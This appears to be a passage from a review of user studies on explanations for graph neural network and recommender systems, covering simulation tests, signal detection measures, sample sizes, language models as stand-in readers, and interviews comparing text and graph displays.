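Predicting the effect of a change is harder still. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, call this counterfactual simulation. The participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a different input. The recruiter who expects the warehouse vacancy's sum to fall to 0.4 without stock control, when it falls to −0.46, would fail such a test. Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023), in *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, describe a more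 active version in which participants edit a text one step at a time and try to change the model's confidence as much as possible. A bigger change per edit indicates a better understanding of the model.

### Spotting wrong predictions

A recruiter who can perfectly predict a model's outputs may still not know when those outputs are wrong. To test whether people can tell, researchers show them a mix of right and wrong predictions and record which ones they accept. The acceptance rate by itself measures trust, so researchers need a separate measure of how well people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

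Signal detection theory provides one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate H as the share of correct AI advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F as the share of incorrect advice that they accept. It counts only cases where the person had first decided differently, since agreeing with advice that matches your own opinion says little about how you judge it. Sensitivity, or d′, and bias, or c, are then

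d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that a person accepts right and wrong predictions equally often. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting.

Suppose a recruiter accepts 90% of the correct matches and 80% of the wrong ones. Then sensitivity is d′ = 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 and bias is c = −1.06. The recruiter trusts the model a great deal and has little ability to check it. A colleague who accepts 70% of the correct matches and 30% of the wrong ones has a d′ of 1.05 and no bias (c = 0).

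Plain accuracy can wrongly rank the trusting recruiter above the more discerning colleague. If 90 of 100 matches are correct, the recruiter judges 83 correctly (accepting 81 correct matches and rejecting 2 wrong ones), while the colleague judges only 70 correctly. Someone who accepts every match without looking judges 90 correctly.

d′ needs plenty of test cases, especially wrong predictions. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make it infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding half to each count and one to each total. With ten correct and ten wrong matches, a recruiter who accepts nine and eight of them gets a corrected d′ of 0.35. Accepting one more correct match raises it to 0.94, so a single click can more than double the score.

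*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes the same kind of analysis for explainable recommender systems, with a measure of sensitivity that doesn't assume normal distributions. The analysis is harder for recommendations because someone has to decide which ones are wrong, and this can be unclear. For example, a job candidate who was never interviewed might have done the job well.

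### Decision accuracy and time

The most practical measure is how good people's final decisions are when they see the explanation. It needs a comparison with people who see only the model's predictions, because anyone who follows a model that is right 90% of the time will decide well, whatever the explanation looks like. If the explanation does improve decisions, people may be catching more of the model's errors or accepting more of its correct predictions, so researchers should report both rates.

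Decision tasks take more effort to run than ratings or forward simulation, and many studies use these as substitutes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn about such substitutes in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*.

Time is hard to interpret on its own. People may decide faster because a display is clear or because they find it persuasive and stop looking. In the disease-risk study, participants spent an average of 3.16 minutes on the full structure of the model and 2.94 minutes on the short text explanation. Xuan and colleagues think this suggests that people put more effort into complex explanations, but the 13-second difference could equally be due to confusion or more text to read. Time is more informative when accuracy stays the same or improves.

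### Who sees what, and in which order

In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one version of a display, and researchers compare groups. Nothing carries over from one version to another, but people differ widely in ability, which can hide a real effect. In a within-subject design, each participant sees every version, and researchers compare each person's results across versions. This can cause order effects, because people learn, get tired, or judge a later display against an earlier one.

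Xuan and colleagues showed each participant all four kinds of explanation, but for only one type of model, either a logistic regression or a decision tree. To limit order effects, they randomised the sequence and used a different disease and patient for each explanation. They also checked that scores didn't rise as participants went on.

In some forward simulation studies, people predict the model's output first without explanations and then with them, a procedure described in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026). Any improvement could come from the explanations or from having a second attempt. A control group that makes both attempts without explanations would separate the two effects.

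Scores also don't show how people reached their answers. In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they work, so a researcher can learn, for example, that someone took a thick line to mean that two nodes are similar. Talking slows people down and may make them more careful, so their times and scores aren't comparable with those of people working silently. Researchers can analyse only a few sessions in depth.

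The most important comparison for attention is with a random-weight control, in which some participants see the same display with made-up weights. If real weights do no better than random ones, the weights themselves haven't helped. A comparison with no display can't isolate the effect of the weights, because a graph also shows which skills the candidate and vacancy share, and that alone might help people. For a fair test, the two displays should look alike, for example by shuffling the real weights among each node's neighbours to keep the same line thicknesses. Schellingerhout and colleagues included a random-weight control in their study of the job recommender.

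### How many people a study needs

User studies of explanations are often small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In the healthcare review, 21 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of them acknowledged this as a limitation.

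Suppose 10 recruiters see real attention weights and another 10 see random ones. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. If scores on a checking test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, real weights would have to raise the average by about 20 points to give that chance. Detecting half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points, with the same probability would take about 64 people per group. In a within-subject design, where all 20 recruiters see both versions, the detectable difference falls to about 0.66 standard deviations, or 10 points, if each person's two scores are moderately correlated (0.5).

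*Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people read too much into explanations, is an example of adequate sample-size planning. Its power calculation, which assumed a medium-sized effect, gave a target of about 53 people in each of six conditions, and 316 people gave valid responses. The number of explanations also matters. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) used 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, enough to reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more between automated scores and people's judgements.

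The human study by Pruthi and colleagues is hard to interpret because its sample was small. They divided 30 people into three groups. People who had learned from random explanations correctly predicted the model's output 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the three were equally good. If the groups were the same size, the reported p-value of 0.14 for attention against random implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 14-point advantage for random explanations to a 2-point advantage for attention. A large benefit from attention therefore looks unlikely in this task, but a small one is still possible.

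### Machines as stand-in readers

Because human studies are slow and expensive, some researchers replace the participants with other models. Teufel, Torresi and Friederich did this for explanations of GNNs. They start with two identical student models. One learns only the answers for a set of training graphs, while the other also learns to reproduce the explanations. Both then make predictions for new graphs without seeing any explanations. The score is the median difference in performance over repeated runs, usually 25:

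STS = median(performance with explanations − performance without).

On artificial graphs with known explanations, learning from the explanations raised the student models' accuracy by 12 percentage points when they had 100 training graphs. With 500, the students reached about 98% with or without the explanations, another ceiling effect. The 12-point gain came from MEGAN students, which are built to learn explanations. Two other types of student barely learned the explanations and gained only 1 or 2 points, although the explanations were perfect.

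Teufel and colleagues also used molecules, and the task was to predict whether each one causes mutations. They kept only molecules for which a particular chemical group determined the label. Marking that group raised the student models' accuracy by 13 points. MEGAN's explanations raised it by 12, GNNExplainer's by 9 and gradients by 7, while random explanations had no significant effect. The test didn't include ordinary attention weights, and MEGAN's explanations may have had an advantage because the students were also MEGAN models.

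These students learn the true labels, not the outputs of the model that produced the explanation. The explanation that ranked first in the mutation test didn't come from a model. If a GNN relied on an irrelevant clue but its explainer highlighted the right chemical group, the explanation would still score well. Teufel and colleagues therefore describe usefulness in this sense as largely separate from faithfulness.

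Bad explanations also affect GNN students and people differently. Random importance scores did not reduce the students' accuracy, because the scores contained no pattern to learn. Consistently wrong explanations did reduce it once they replaced at least 80% of the true ones. Even random weights can mislead people, because people read their own expectations into a display.

Pruthi and colleagues tested attention explanations on student models and on people. One student model, trained on 2,000 film reviews, matched the original model's predictions 95.2% of the time with attention explanations, 92.4% with random ones and 92.6% with none. Attention ranked first or close to first for every type of student model, including one with no attention layer. But people who learned from attention explanations did no better than those who learned from random ones. The two tests weren't equivalent, since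 people saw only 40 explained reviews and few people took part. Still, someone who had run only the test on models would have expected attention to help people too.

More recent studies use large language models as readers in place of people, since the models can take in an explanation as text. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) justifies this by citing an established correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of how useful explanations are. The correlation gives some support, but people can judge an explanation useful without being able to use it to check anything.

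*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that language models can predict a classifier's outputs without relying on the explanation. Four language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 after seeing only a task description and the class names. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about how it behaved. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. In one test on biographies, the average score was 0.712 both with an explanation that gave "teeth" as a sign of a dentist and with one that gave "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that the person was not a dentist.

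Hiding the class names created another problem. When the classes were renamed "Class_0" and "Class_1", the best explanation simply named the hidden class. Once the reader knew that Class_0 meant "surgeon", it could predict the classifier's answers without learning how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of giveaway as a baseline, using several readers, and testing on many of the classifier's mistakes. Their readers were language models with at most 15 billion parameters that didn't reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

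Hong and Roth found larger benefits when a language model had to predict another model's answers to new questions about a passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18. Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results match what people would do.

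A stand-in, such as a student model, can show with little effort whether an explanation contains information that a learner could use, but not whether a lay user would notice that information in a drawing. The student model receives weights of 0.24 and 0.30 as exact numbers, whereas a recruiter sees two lines of nearly the same thickness. A poor result from a stand-in doesn't mean that people would also do poorly, because they can look beyond the display, for instance at the candidate's CV.

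## Interviews, preference surveys and tool trials

Most researchers who have shown graph explanations to people asked for their opinions. These show what confuses people and what they are willing to use, but the explanation people prefer isn't always the one they understand best, as researchers have found with book recommendations.

### Six interviews about job matches

For *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev interviewed two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives who hire staff. They found the participants through personal connections and with help from Randstad, the largest recruitment agency in the Netherlands. The participants' knowledge of AI ranged from none to a bachelor's degree in a related field.

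The explanations came from a GATv2 model trained on the Zhaopin data. After a shared first layer, the model has one layer for the candidate's side of the match and another for the company's, and each side has its own explanation. The interviewees saw the explanations in three formats: a graph of the weighted paths between candidate and vacancy, in full and simplified versions; a bar chart of each node's summed incoming weights; and a text summary that ChatGPT wrote from the graph.

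The model ranked matches poorly, scoring 0.26 on a measure of the ten top-ranked results where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore hand-picked examples that seemed sensible and came from industries anyone could judge. This kept the interviews focused on the format but gave interviewees no chance to spot a bad explanation.

The researchers analysed the interviews with grounded theory, a method that builds categories from what people say instead of starting with fixed ones. They first labelled individual statements. For example, they labelled one candidate's remark about not wanting to spend time "dissecting a graph" as being about the bother of extracting information carefully. They then grouped the labels into categories and wrote one overall theory for each role, each based on what two people said. The theory for candidates was that they want to judge a vacancy at a glance and explore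 the details only if it looks interesting.

Both candidates preferred text, ideally short, with the salary and travel distance at the top. Both recruiters also preferred text, partly because it gave them talking points for persuading a client, but they disagreed about how long it should be. The company representatives preferred the simplified graph. Their comments included one about having to read the text four times and another that the full graph "should be banned". Nobody liked the bar chart, whose bars for other candidates and vacancies meant nothing to the interviewees.

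A candidate who knew a lot about AI chose text, while the company representatives preferred the graph, although neither had a strong background in AI. The researchers had expected people who knew about AI to prefer the graph and everyone else to prefer text. They suggest that experience with charts matters more. The company representatives may also have preferred the graph because their text was hard to follow, as the company-side explanation was more abstract and involved more steps.

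Schellingerhout (2024) also reports, in *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, that the company representatives leaned towards text at first. They switched to the graph during the interviews, once they had learned to read it, so a five-minute survey would have recorded a preference for text.

### What the interviewees took the graph to mean

After the interviewer corrected one candidate's interpretation of the drawing, the candidate concluded that the thin lines were "side tracks that weren't successful". This is still not quite right, because the messages on thin lines also go into the model's sum.

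Others assumed that a node closer in the graph was a better match. The paths to a recommended vacancy often ran through other vacancies, and the candidates wondered why the system hadn't recommended those, since they seemed closer. One company representative would have chosen a different candidate for the same reason. In a message-passing model, a node in the middle of a path may only be passing on information, so being fewer steps away doesn't make it a better match.

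The interviewees could often name the most and least important features but not explain how they fitted together, so the researchers added an interview question that asks people to restate the explanation in their own words. Picking out the thickest line is much easier, and someone who can do it may still not know why the model recommended the job.

The recruiters said they would always check a match against the CV and the vacancy text. The company representatives were wary of phrases like "relevant experience" and wanted to see for themselves whether the experience was relevant. This is a sensible way to check a prediction, but it relies on the documents rather than the attention weights.

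Other remarks suggest that an explanation might lead people to check less. One candidate said that the text would take away any doubts. A company representative would use the simplified graph as a quick sanity check, and would trust a model that performed well enough if the graph looked reasonable. Another comment was that people start questioning a model only when its prediction differs from what they expected. Someone who works this way will miss mistakes that look plausible. The same team later ran an experiment with 30 people that compared real weights with random ones.

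### When the recruiter and the model have different reasons

Asking people for their own reasons before showing them the model's is more informative than asking whether they find an explanation sensible. Schellingerhout, Medentsiy and Marx did this with six Randstad recruiters in *Explainable Career Path Predictions using Neural Models* (2022). Three neural networks, none of them a graph model, had predicted people's next jobs from careers represented as sequences of jobs. The explanations used attention weights, gradients or both to show which features and past jobs had mattered.

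Each recruiter saw one prediction from each model and spread 100 points over features such as previous jobs, education and skills, according to how relevant each seemed. The correlations between the recruiters' average points and the models' importance scores were 0.14, 0.15 and 0.44. The models gave more importance to previous jobs and employers, while the recruiters gave more to education and skills. With only twelve features, a correlation would need to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so even 0.44 could be due to chance. The model with the highest correlation also had the largest average difference from the recruiters' points, so it isn't clear which model agreed with them best.

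Low agreement doesn't make an explanation unfaithful, since the models may really have relied on job titles where a recruiter would look at skills.

Five of the recruiters then rated the explanations. Average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.6 out of 10 for the different kinds of explanation, and from 6.0 to 6.8 for the models' general usefulness. Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude that all the explanations were useful to recruiters, though they acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm conclusions. But the best of the three models predicted the next job correctly on its first try only 26% of the time, and the recruiters weren't asked to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

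### Preferring the display that is further from the calculation

*Evaluating Explainable Interfaces for a Knowledge Graph-Based Recommender System* (Purificato, Manikandan and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of explaining why a system had recommended a research paper. The 23 participants were researchers at a German institute that studies textbooks. They worked in fields from computer science to history and were colleagues of two of the study's authors.

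One interface explained each recommendation with a sentence, for example saying that it was based on the user's research interests and activities, and a drawing of a path from the user to the paper. The other showed a percentage and a bar chart. Each researcher used both interfaces, in random order, and rated their agreement with statements about each. They preferred the sentence and path, and their answers on trust and confidence also favoured that version.

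The system represented people and papers as vectors, without using a graph neural network or attention. It calculated three similarity scores for each pair, one based on topics, one on interests and activities, and one on departments. The bar chart showed these three scores, and the percentage was their average. The method that learned the vectors sampled random walks through the graph, but the final score only compared vectors and didn't use the path. The participants therefore preferred the display that had less to do with how the system calculated its score.

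The two interfaces differed in several other ways, so this result doesn't show that people prefer unfaithful explanations. The preferred interface also listed the top three papers for each kind of similarity, and some survey statements were worded differently for the two interfaces. In follow-up interviews, most of those who explained their preference cited a lack of technical background. One did not understand the percentage and the charts at first but found the sentence and graph easy.

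Another interviewee, from the humanities, had a more mixed reaction. The explanations took effort, felt "a little scary" and made this person "more critical of the quality of the system". That reaction would probably lower the trust score on an agreement scale, but users may need to be more critical to check a recommendation.

### Text against drawings in larger surveys

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people to choose between a text and a drawing of part of a graph. Both were meant to explain how a GNN recognises a whole class of nodes, not why it made a single prediction. A language model had written the texts by turning patterns in the GNN's predictions into short rules. Each person made five choices, and they chose the text 200 times out of 300.

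All the participants had a background in computing or engineering and at least a basic knowledge of machine learning, so the result isn't about lay users. The drawings didn't show attention weights either.

The headline figure comes from a test that pools all 300 choices as if they were independent. But 60 people made five choices each, and someone who likes reading will tend to choose text every time. If the correlation between each person's answers were 0.3, the 300 choices would contain as much information as about 136 independent ones. Armgaan and colleagues also counted by person, which avoids this problem. Forty-five people chose text more often and 15 the drawing, so the preference for text among these participants is real.

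The team chose only five pairs of explanations, from three datasets. A different five might have given a different result, however many people had voted, so counting by person doesn't make up for the small number of explanations. For one question, the team picked a small, simple drawing to check that people weren't choosing text out of habit. People still preferred text, by 36 to 24. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was almost the same as the 38 to 22 preference for text on another question, so the check gives little evidence about whether simpler drawings would change people's minds.

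The content may also have favoured text. One of the team's rules for an artificial dataset is that a node outside any house-shaped group has at least six neighbours that are also outside. This rule is easy to state in words, but a drawing can only give an example, so the viewer has to guess which parts are essential. To make the comparison fairer, the team removed node features from the texts because the drawings couldn't show them. But attention weights for a single job match apply to particular links, which a drawing can show directly, so the survey doesn't show which format suits them better.

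An example from the same paper shows why preference is a poor guide to faithfulness. On a question-and-answer website, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, yet the rule for the GNN's "inactive" class was that at least half of a user's neighbours are inactive. When the team examined the predictions, they found that the GNN had wrongly labelled the neighbours as inactive too, so the rule accurately described a model that was wrong about the users. The team needed the true labels and the model's other predictions to discover this. A participant with only the rule and some knowledge of the website might reasonably have rejected it.

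In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) also tested text, but as a narrative. They had GPT-4o turn GNNExplainer's output into a narrative about why a GNN had predicted a basketball player's salary level or a film's rating. Twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners saw the original graph and feature chart, the narrative, and the two together, and rated each from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Graph and chart | Narrative | Both |
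|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| It gave me insight into the factors | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| I am satisfied with its clarity and thoroughness | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| I feel confident in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| It is convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| It is suitable for communicating predictions | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
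| I would be likely to use it | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The narrative did significantly better than the graph and chart on the four statements about understandability, satisfaction, convincingness and communication, and the combination did significantly better on all eight statements. Adding the graph to the narrative made a significant difference only for communication, which suggests that the text accounted for most of the improvement.

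The narratives may be convincing partly for reasons unrelated to the model. GNNExplainer had found that the number of games a player had appeared in was important. GPT-4o added that playing in many games "often signals competence and reliability", which is a reasonable guess about basketball, but GNNExplainer had not found this in the model. The same narrative presented the player's Twitter connections as support for the high salary prediction. However, an importance score doesn't show that a connection raised the prediction, and one of the heavily weighted connections was to a player with a low salary.

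Readers, including the 20 specialists, can't tell from the narrative alone which sentences came from the explainer and which from the language model's general knowledge. Cedro and Martens also intend the method to help people without technical training, who are less likely to know that an importance score has no direction. None of them took part, and the participants didn't have to answer any questions about what the model had done.

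### Doctors judging drug predictions

DrugExplorer helps medical experts decide which of a GNN's suggested new uses for existing drugs deserve further study. Wang, Huang and colleagues designed it around the way experts already explain what a drug does (*Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*). For instance, ibuprofen treats pain by inhibiting COX, a protein involved in producing pain signals. The tool therefore shows paths that start at a drug, pass through proteins and biological processes, and end at a disease.

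The team tried attention and GNNExplainer as sources for the paths but chose GraphMask, a post-hoc explainer that removes unnecessary edges, because of its high fidelity. Their findings about users are still relevant to attention displays, because both use thicker lines to show greater importance.

In a test, twelve medical professionals from outside the team each judged 16 predicted treatments, of which 12 were correct. The participants knew the basic concepts of machine learning but weren't experts in it. They judged four predictions with paths, four with a drawing of the surrounding subgraph, four with the important neighbours of the drug and the disease, and four with only the model's confidence score.

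| Display | Correct judgements | Participants' confidence (1 to 5) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 79% | 3.5 | 58 seconds |
| Subgraph | 67% | 3.2 | 92 seconds |
| Neighbouring nodes | 54% | 2.7 | 93 seconds |
| Model's score only | 54% | 2.4 | 18 seconds |

People were significantly more accurate with paths than with neighbouring nodes or the score alone. Paths and subgraphs differed significantly only in how long people took. Neither subgraphs nor neighbouring nodes significantly improved accuracy over the score alone.

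People who saw the paths were right only slightly more often than someone who accepted every prediction, who would have been right 75% of the time because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct. With the score alone, people were wrong 46% of the time although only a quarter of the predictions were wrong, so they must have rejected many correct ones. The paths may have helped mainly by making people more willing to accept predictions. Wang and colleagues report only one overall accuracy figure for each display, so it isn't clear whether the paths also helped people catch mistakes.

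Three participants changed their opinions of the displays after using them. During the tutorial, one of them called the subgraph "so much better than others". After judging the 16 predictions, they said that the paths contained all the necessary information in a more straightforward form, and that the subgraph was only "more visually appealing". Wang and colleagues warn that people may give inaccurate feedback if they haven't used an explanation for a real task. Most preference surveys, including the two that compared text with drawings, collect feedback without giving people such a task.

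Ten of the participants then explored DrugExplorer and discussed it. All ten said they had no difficulty understanding its explanations, but three mentioned that the differences between the explanations and real biological mechanisms could be confusing. For example, a thick line is easy to mistake for a strong biological relationship, when it means only that the edge was important to the prediction. A recruiter could similarly mistake a thick line between a candidate and a skill for a sign that the candidate is very good at it.

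All the doctors said they relied first on their own knowledge, and nine said they then looked at the explanation to confirm their decision. When they didn't know the drug or the disease, they considered whether the path made medical sense. Five regarded a direct path from disease to protein to drug as strong evidence, while one dismissed a longer path through a shared part of the body as closer to correlation than causation. When the display showed only neighbouring nodes, some people supplied the missing connection from their own knowledge but were less confident in the result.

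Expert knowledge of this kind can help users assess a prediction even if they know little about AI. An experienced recruiter could probably do something similar with a path through a previous job. A patient looking at a path through COX, or a job seeker who doesn't know how employers in an industry choose staff, would have much less knowledge to judge the path with. Neither the doctor nor the patient could tell from the drawing whether the model had used the path.

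### Letting users change the graph

A tool that reruns the model can show what would happen if a link were missing, which a picture can't. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) presents a tool that lets users add or remove nodes and edges and then see the new prediction and explanation. If the model is a GAT, the tool also shows the selected node's attention weights as a bar chart. In principle, the recruiter could delete the warehouse vacancy's link to stock control and see the effect instead of guessing.

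Singh and Mukherjea demonstrate this on a paper in the Cora citation network that belongs to the class "Theory" but that the model labelled "Neural Networks". Three of its four neighbours also had the wrong label. When Singh and Mukherjea removed the link to one of these neighbours, the model's prediction changed to "Theory".

They take this as confirmation of GNNExplainer's finding that the link was influential. But GNNExplainer had given the four links almost equal scores, three of 0.74 and one of 0.73, so its output gave no reason to pick that link over the others. Removing each of the four in turn would have shown whether that link mattered more than the others. The model also had no attention mechanism, so the example doesn't show what happens to attention weights after an edit. The tool's attention chart appears in a separate example, which compares two models' explanations of the same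 correct prediction and involves no editing.

Both examples come from the team itself. No outside user has tested the tool in a study, and Singh and Mukherjea say such studies are needed. The demonstration also depended on knowledge that most users lack. The team knew the paper's true class, so they knew there was a mistake to investigate, and they could see that most of its neighbours had the wrong label too. A recruiter looking at a new match doesn't know whether it is good and doesn't have the true labels of the neighbouring nodes.

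Some newer tools aren't designed for lay users. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph models of the Earth's oceans and atmosphere, follows the workflow of a model developer, from inspecting the graph for badly specified elements to examining predictions. One of its summaries adds up the absolute values of each input's attribution scores, which removes their signs. A developer can look up how the summary works and examine the original scores, but a lay user who saw only the total might assume that a large one meant the input supported the prediction.

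Editing would be easier to adapt for lay users than a developer's dashboard, because removing a skill and trying again requires no knowledge of attention. It would let a recruiter test whether a connection drawn with a thick line affects the model's prediction, which no static display allows. The recruiter would still have to choose useful edits, and could wrongly conclude that the model ignores skills if removing one of several changed nothing.

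## Studies that measure how well people understand graph explanations

People can like a graph explanation, and even edit it, while misunderstanding why the model made its prediction. To measure understanding, researchers have to ask people what they think the model did and score their answers. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) did this for book recommendations and also asked people which explanation they preferred. People ranked a graph first most often but scored higher on understanding with a plain sentence. The preference result is believable, but problems with the understanding score put the other result in doubt.

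### How twelve people read a graph of books

Delarue and colleagues began by interviewing twelve volunteers from their university for half an hour each. Four described themselves as experts on AI and recommender systems, and two as non-experts. The other six, whom the team called insiders, were familiar with AI and had a general idea of how recommenders work.

Each participant saw a recommendation in a drawing that linked readers to the books they had rated. The drawing included books the participant had read, along with other readers and their books. A thick line meant a high rating and a thin line a low one. Participants thought aloud about whether the recommendation was relevant and what had led to it. The team didn't tell them how the algorithm worked or why these particular readers were in the drawing.

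Participants mostly judged the recommended book rather than the drawing that explained it. Those who knew the author called the recommendation relevant straight away, while those who didn't know the book said they couldn't tell, or asked about its genre or author first. One person approved of a book by a favourite author without seeing any connection between the book and the explanation. Only two participants were non-experts, and they tended not to follow the links at all. If other lay users do the same, they can't learn much from the thickness of a line, however faithful it is.

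The insiders and experts followed the links to find readers with similar taste. Participants also read the drawing as a measure of popularity, counting how many people had liked the recommended book. These are different theories of how the recommender works, and participants could not use the drawing to choose between them.

Thin lines confused some participants here too. One said that a thick line beside a very thin one "confuses me a bit", and another didn't understand what the thin lines were for. They meant that a reader disliked a book, which is a much more familiar idea than a node taking in little of a neighbour's message, as a thin line means in an attention display. Some insiders suggested putting numbers on the links instead. The experts as a group found the graph easy to interpret, but even one of them couldn't see whether they were close to the other readers.

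Participants at every level said they usually understood the recommendations they received from recommender systems in general, but they disagreed about what information such systems use. Some thought mainly of age, gender and interests, others of similar users, and others of their own clicks and purchases. People with incompatible ideas of where recommendations come from can evidently all feel that they understand them.

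### Text, graph and SHAP for the same recommendation

The interviewees wanted to know more about the books, so the team redrew the graph with books as the only nodes. A line joined two books if the same person had read both, and a thicker line meant more shared readers. Colours showed similarities in genre, author and other characteristics, and a black circle marked the recommended book.

The team compared this graph with two other displays. One was a sentence saying, for example, that the system recommended *Howl's Moving Castle* because it was similar to *Atonement* and two other books in the reader's history. The other used SHAP to show how important different features were to the recommendation. A short paragraph introduced each display and explained how to read it.

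The 66 participants came from the university and its affiliated laboratories, and from a Reddit forum where people volunteer for surveys. Only 11 were non-experts; 32 were insiders and 23 were experts. Each participant chose a favourite from five sets of ten books, received a recommendation based on that set, and saw all three displays in random order. For each display, they rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The questionnaire took about ten minutes.

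| Measure | Differences between the displays |
|---|---|
| Objective understanding | Text scored higher than the graph (p = .046); SHAP did not differ significantly from either |
| Subjective understanding | No significant difference (p = .104) |
| Usability | Text (p < .001) and the graph (p = .043) scored higher than SHAP; text and the graph did not differ significantly (p = .418) |
| Curiosity | No significant difference (p = .514) |

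At the end, participants ranked the three displays. Of the 66 people, 29 (44%) put the graph first, 24 put it second and 13 put it last, so it was not the favourite of a majority, as Delarue and colleagues say it was. More than 35 people put SHAP last. If people had chosen at random, about 22 would have put the graph first, give or take 4, so its lead is suggestive at best. A test of the rankings was significant (p = .015), but it covers all six possible orders of the displays, and SHAP's unpopularity may account for much of the result.

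The low ratings for SHAP may also be due more to how its values were drawn than to the method itself. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that developers can show the same values as simple bar charts or as more advanced plots, which convey more information but may be harder to read.

People's reported understanding of the recommendation did not differ significantly between displays. If the graph did leave them with a less accurate idea of the recommender, they don't seem to have noticed. A study that asked only "do you understand why the system recommended this?" would have found no significant difference between the displays.

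### What "objective understanding" measured

A test of objective understanding normally has right and wrong answers. Delarue and colleagues instead averaged people's agreement with three statements about the recommendation:

1. The system recommended the book because it is similar to the books I chose.
2. The preferences I share with other readers counted only a little.
3. The system recommended the book because it is popular with other readers.

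The first statement gives text an advantage, because the text display uses almost the same words. A participant could read "because it is similar to", find those words in the questionnaire and agree without learning anything about the recommender. The statement tests whether text readers understood the sentence, while participants who saw the graph had to work out the same message from colours and lines.

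Judging which answers are correct also requires knowing how the recommender worked, which the paper doesn't describe. It defines each score as the average of the ratings and doesn't mention reversing any of them. Taken literally, this definition gives the highest score to someone who strongly agrees with all three statements, even though the second is that other readers hardly mattered and the third is that the book was chosen for its popularity with them.

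The second statement is a particular problem with the graph display because the lines represent shared readers. A person who reads them carefully will probably conclude that other readers did matter, and disagree with the statement. Suppose this person rates the three statements 4, 1 and 3, for an average of 2.7, while someone who read only the sentence rates them 5, 4 and 2, for an average of 3.7. If the recommender did use other people's reading, the person with the lower score understood it better.

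This might also explain why text had a clear advantage over the graph among the experts (p = .022), while the team found no difference among the non-experts. Delarue and colleagues suggest that experts have preconceived ideas about recommenders, which complex displays may contradict more than a vague sentence does. But in the interviews, the experts and insiders followed the links, while the non-experts ignored them. The experts in the larger study may therefore have scored lower with the graph because they took its lines seriously. The published figures can't settle this, because they don't show the answers to each statement separately.

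Two of the scales were also unreliable. McDonald's ω estimates how consistently a set of questions measures a single thing, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Subjective understanding scored 0.84, but objective understanding scored only 0.64 and usability 0.48. The team had dropped the only usability question that asked whether participants themselves had found the display hard to read and understand, because it didn't fit with the others. The remaining two asked whether most people would learn to read the explanation quickly and whether the recommender was interpretable.

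The main result is also close to the significance threshold. Its p-value of .046 is corrected for comparing three displays, but not for testing four measures. The overall effect of the display on objective understanding had a p-value of .043, and a standard correction for four measures would have required one below .0125.

The study provides very little evidence either way about lay users. It had 11 participants, who each saw every display. Assuming moderately correlated scores, a difference between displays would have had to be nearly a full standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

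### Do lay users understand text better?

According to Delarue and colleagues, lay users in an earlier study, *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021), did perform better with textual explanations than with visual ones, even though people preferred the visual ones. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, adds that novices in the Szymanski study benefited less from explanations than experts did and were more prone to "illusory satisfaction", being satisfied with explanations that had not helped them much.

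Both studies suggest that people may prefer a display they do worse with. Szymanski and colleagues found the advantage of text among lay users, whereas Delarue and colleagues found it among experts. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the visual explanations in the earlier study weren't specifically graphs. The participants in the earlier study are more relevant to a recruiter without AI training, although the later study tested a more relevant display.

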